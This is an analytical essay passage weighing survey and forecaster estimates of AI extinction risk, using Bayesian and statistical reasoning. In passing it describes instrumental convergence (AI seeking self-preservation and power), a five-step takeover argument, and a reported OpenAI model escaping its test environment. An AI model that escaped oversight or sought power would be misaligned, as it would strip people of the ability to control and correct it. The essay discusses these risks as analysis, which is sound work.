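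Most survey answers aren't probabilities. An answer like "somewhat concerned" isn't a prediction, so it can't be well or badly calibrated. Answers that give a probability can't be checked directly, but they can be compared with the views of experts and of forecasters with a track record, and with arguments about how AI could cause extinction.

### German academics and the German public

Brauner and colleagues also asked 119 academic AI experts how likely they thought it was that AI "destroys humanity" within ten years. The experts' average expectancy was −76.0%, compared with −19.8% for the public. On the original scale from 1 (will not happen) to 6, these are about 1.6 and 3.0. If the experts are right, the German public was too worried.

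Each expert rated 15 of the 71 statements, so only about 25 experts rated this one. Even with so few, chance can't explain the 56-point gap. On a scale from −100 to +100, answers that average −76 have a standard deviation of at most about 65, so the margin of error for 25 people is at most about 25 points.

The choice of experts is a bigger problem. Brauner and colleagues recruited a convenience sample by contacting roughly 450 researchers and encouraging them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts in the sample, 77 lived in Germany and 11 reported only basic knowledge of AI.

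The experts' low rating is also consistent with a risk that many people would find alarming. An expert who put the chance of extinction within ten years at 5% would probably choose 1 or 2 on the scale, as would one who put it at one in a billion. An expert who expected extinction in 2060 should choose 1.

The experts seem to have taken the statement about AI destroying humanity more literally than the public did. They rated its value at −80.8%, close to the bottom of the scale, while the public rated it at −43.4%. But the experts rated its risk at +30.7%, far below the +74.4% they gave to AI knowing everything about them, so they may also have been answering from quick impressions. Brauner and colleagues warn against reading too much into the absolute expectancy ratings, because experts tend to forecast only slightly better than laypeople.

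### Larger surveys of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). They asked for percentages, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

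Wording affected these experts' answers too. One random group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would cause extinction or disempowerment, and its median was 10%. That is higher than the median for AI causing this outcome in any way, although losing control is only one of the ways, so it looks like the conjunction fallacy. The researchers also expected AI to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but to be able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks.

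Some of their forecasts already look wrong. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI announced its AI's progress in mathematics in October 2026 with a collection of manuscripts.

Critics say the survey exaggerates researchers' fears. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part after reading the questions because many of them assumed an "existential-risk perspective". If many sceptics did the same, the respondents would be more worried than AI researchers as a whole.

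AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's leader, answers this charge. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. The median was also 5% among researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, so activists can't have produced that figure by answering in large numbers.

But if people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else, many of the 5% answers may be improvised, like the public's answers. Someone who builds image-recognition software knows a lot about AI but may never have thought about how it could end humanity.

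Researchers seem much less worried about extinction when they name their own concerns. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) describes a University College London survey in which very few researchers named existential risk in response to an open-ended question. The site is a weak source for the 3%, but a low figure would be unsurprising, because a researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation first, just as voters still name prices when they consider extinction likely. According to AI Impacts, only 4% of the researchers invited to the University College London survey responded, compared with 15% for its own.

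In Grace and colleagues' survey, 55% of researchers thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research, which supports the view that public fear is poorly informed. But researchers in the same survey gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, so they evidently thought there was some danger apart from the misunderstandings.

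Well-known individuals disagree far more than these medians suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy). More recently, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without giving a date. People who announce their estimates aren't typical of the field, but their numbers differ so much that most of them must be badly wrong.

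### Do the worried experts know more?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the claim that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to preserve itself and gain power, because both would help it reach that goal. About 63% of the experts had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

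Another idea was scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Among those who knew it well or fairly well, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

People may be calm because they haven't heard the arguments, and would worry if they did. It's also possible that people who are already worried seek out the arguments, learn the vocabulary, and in some cases make a career of it.

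The link itself is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with calling catastrophic risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variance. A few specialists could have produced most of that. Safety researchers made up 9% of the sample, and most came from a single AI safety fellowship. On a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 for agreement that the risks are overstated, while academics averaged 3.27. From these averages, the correlation between being a safety researcher and calling the risks overstated is about −0.4. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, that small group would by itself create a correlation of about

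$$-0.4\times 0.5=-0.2$$

even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else. Only about 10% of the people Field invited took part, and he acknowledges that those already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

The Harvard audience offers some evidence for each reading. People new to the arguments raised their estimates most, as we'd expect if learning the arguments informs people. But if the arguments had a lasting effect, people who already knew them should have arrived with higher estimates, and Kestin and Soares found that they hadn't. After the talk, those who had known least gave the highest estimates. They may have been reacting to a fresh and persuasive speaker, or the others may have known counterarguments.

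Field also had his participants read short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Their views barely changed, but his sample was too small to detect a modest effect. In the much larger survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave somewhat higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, but again they may have thought more about it because they were worried.

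Even if studying the arguments makes people worry, it doesn't necessarily make their judgement of the risk more accurate. People who know the vocabulary of astrology probably believe in it more than people who don't, and reading about it may well have persuaded some of them.

### Forecasters with a record

In 2022, experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity alongside superforecasters, people who had predicted world events unusually accurately in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the AI experts gave 3%. If the superforecasters' accuracy on other questions carries over to this one, the public's low answers look sound.

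The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by then. Participants who were more accurate on those questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks.

The superforecasters did badly on AI in particular. They gave a 2.3% chance that AI would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while domain experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average chance of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. Their low estimate of the risk that AI will kill everyone could still be right, but it is less reassuring if it depended on slow progress.

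The institute's newer surveys show how much the pace matters. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The table compares the median estimates with the older ones.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
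| AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | 10% |

The last two rows cover disasters that most of humanity would survive, so estimates for extinction alone should be lower.

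Suppose someone accepts the estimates of a 10% risk with rapid progress and a 2% risk in the other scenario, and considers only those two scenarios. If they give rapid progress a 10% chance, their estimate of the overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%. If they raise the chance of rapid progress to 50%, their overall estimate rises to 6%.

The public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), people estimated when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2037 for the public, 2030 for experts and 2028 for superforecasters. The public's median forecast for the end of 2026 was three-hour tasks. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had passed that level by 8 May, while the survey was still running.

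Members of the public also gave a 35% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The public's estimate was the lowest here, the reverse of the German result for extinction. But only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, so the public's lower estimate of harm can't come simply from liking AI more.

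A high estimate for "catastrophe" doesn't imply a high estimate for extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. But $100 billion in losses counted as catastrophic, and a cyberattack could cause that without killing anyone.

### Arguments about how it could happen

Another way to judge the risk is to examine how AI could cause extinction and assess how likely each step is. In one common argument, companies build AI that is better than people at almost everything. Its goals differ from what people want because, as Russell puts it, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". It gains power in pursuit of those goals, people fail to stop it, and everyone dies.

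If each of these five steps has a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. At 90% each, it is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. So two people who disagree only moderately about each step can reach very different conclusions.

The calculation leaves out other routes to extinction, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen, so the total risk could be higher. It can also make the danger look too small, because almost any event seems improbable if people divide it into enough steps and hesitate to give any step a probability above 90%.

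AI researchers disagree about the steps. In the 2023 survey, 54% called the problem Russell describes very important or among the most important in the field. But the median researcher thought advanced AI was less likely than not to take actions to gain power by 2043, the only one of 11 possible traits rated that way. In Field's survey, 51% expected self-preservation drives to emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, while 37% thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own.

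These arguments have an advantage over opinion polls because researchers can test some of their steps before any catastrophe. Engagious described to its focus groups an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment. The escape is evidence against the idea that AI systems are tools that stay where people put them, but it is much weaker evidence that such a system could kill everyone.

### What a low poll result adds

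Bayes' rule shows how much a calm public should change someone's mind. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't:

$$\text{posterior odds}=\text{prior odds}\times\text{likelihood ratio}$$

The prior odds describe how likely the person thought the claim was before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds describe how likely they should think it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how likely such evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

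Suppose Elena thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high, meaning that AI will probably destroy humanity unless governments intervene. She then reads a poll in which most people call extinction unlikely. She thinks such results would be 0.8 times as common if the risk is high as if it is low. Her new odds are

$$\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times 0.8\approx 0.089$$

which is a probability of 0.089/1.089, or about 8.2%. The poll has reassured her a little. If she thought low results equally common in both cases, the ratio would be 1 and she should stay at 10%, however many people took part.

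Low public fear is evidence of low risk only to the extent that people would answer differently if the danger were greater. They could learn of the danger through expert warnings, reports of accidents and their own experience, but these routes are slow and unreliable. A chatbot that helps with homework would seem just as helpful even if its successors were going to be dangerous, and most people never test an AI system for signs that it resists control.

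When a survey lets people choose only two political issues, few will name AI whether the risk is high or low, so a low result should be little evidence of how high the risk is.

The ratio could even be above 1. If calm voters lead governments to neglect safety, low fear adds to the danger. A ratio of 1.2 would raise Elena's 10% to about 11.8%.

### When many answers count as few

Thousands of people can all be wrong, but the average of many judgements is often more accurate than an individual's. In the 2022 tournament, the median forecast was considerably more accurate than a typical participant's. Combining judgements helps because independent errors tend to cancel out, as when one person guesses too high and another too low.

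If everyone makes the same mistake, averaging leaves it in place. For *n* answers whose errors all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the average is about as accurate as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent answers. With 1,000 people and a correlation of only 0.1, that is about ten.

Ten independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.8, would multiply Elena's odds by 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, and her probability would fall from 10% to 1.2%. If all ten merely reflected the same news stories, they would count as one result, and her probability should fall only to about 8.2%.

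People learn about AI from many of the same sources, so positive or negative news coverage can make millions of them calmer or more afraid at the same time. Brauner and colleagues review studies that found mostly positive press coverage of AI over three decades, and others that found more negative headlines after the release of ChatGPT. The public also hears about extinction largely from experts, so someone who counts expert and public opinion as separate evidence may be counting the experts twice.

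*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the question from the AI researcher survey. Their estimates centred on about 10%, but the models had probably learned from much of the same text, including published polls on this question. If the errors in their estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the 241 answers provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

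### How "unlikely" can still be serious

Suppose the public is right that extinction is unlikely, and the true chance is 1%. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths is

$$0.01\times 8\ \text{billion}=80\ \text{million}$$

This is an average over possible outcomes. In 99 cases out of 100 AI kills nobody in this way, and in the other it kills everyone. Someone can correctly answer "very unlikely" and also consider the risk one of the most serious in the world.

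The same calculation gives about 30 million expected deaths at the superforecasters' 0.38%, 800,000 at LeCun's upper limit of 0.01%, and about 270 at the college graduates' 1 in 30 million. The conclusion depends heavily on the size of a very small probability, which surveys measure poorly.

Some people also object to multiplying tiny chances by enormous losses, because doing so could justify attention to almost any imagined catastrophe. This objection is strong when the probability is an unsupported guess, but weaker when it is 1%, since people insure their houses against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. In either case, the expected deaths don't show which policy would reduce the risk, or at what cost.

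### The case that low fear is sound

People have predicted the end of civilisation many times and have always been wrong. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich warned that hundreds of millions would starve to death in the 1970s, but that didn't happen. Someone who dismissed every such warning without studying it would have a perfect record so far. The 2022 tournament gives this attitude some support, because individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't occur.

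None of the past warnings of human extinction came true, but that doesn't show the risk was low, because nobody would be left to look back if one had. Smaller disasters leave survivors, and some warnings of them were correct. People prevented other disasters by acting on the warnings, as programmers did when they repaired computer systems before the year 2000.

Even taken at face value, the record of failed extinction warnings doesn't make the danger negligible. If something has never happened in *n* trials, a standard rule puts its chance of happening in the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). After 20 failed warnings, that gives the next one about a 4.5% chance of being right. But the rule treats all warnings as alike, and a warning about AI could be much better or worse founded than average.

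Expert opinion also supports members of the public who say AI is unlikely to destroy humanity. The German academics strongly doubted that it would happen within ten years, the superforecasters put the chance by 2100 at well under 1%, and most AI researchers thought good outcomes from AI were more likely than bad ones.

But someone who defers to experts has to accept the rest of their answers too. In the 2023 survey, 48% of the researchers who were optimistic overall gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 70% of all researchers wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Expert opinion therefore supports the answer "unlikely" much better than "not at all concerned".

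### The same tests for high fear

Answers that express high fear do no better on these tests. The 73% of Americans who told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were concerned about human survival had heard many of the same warnings in the same few weeks, so their answers are not independent either. The tournament found no link between accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so a good forecasting record can't support people who expect extinction either. Anyone who considers extinction more likely than not also puts the risk far above the median estimate of every expert group in the table.

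If low public fear is evidence that the risk is low, high public fear must be evidence that the risk is high. Elena's ratio of 0.8 could come from expecting 56% of polls to show low fear if the risk is high, and 70% if it is low. Then 44% and 30% would show high fear, a ratio of about 1.47, and reading one of those polls instead should have raised her 10% to about 14%. Anyone who dismisses frightened answers as a product of news coverage also has to ask what produced the calm ones.
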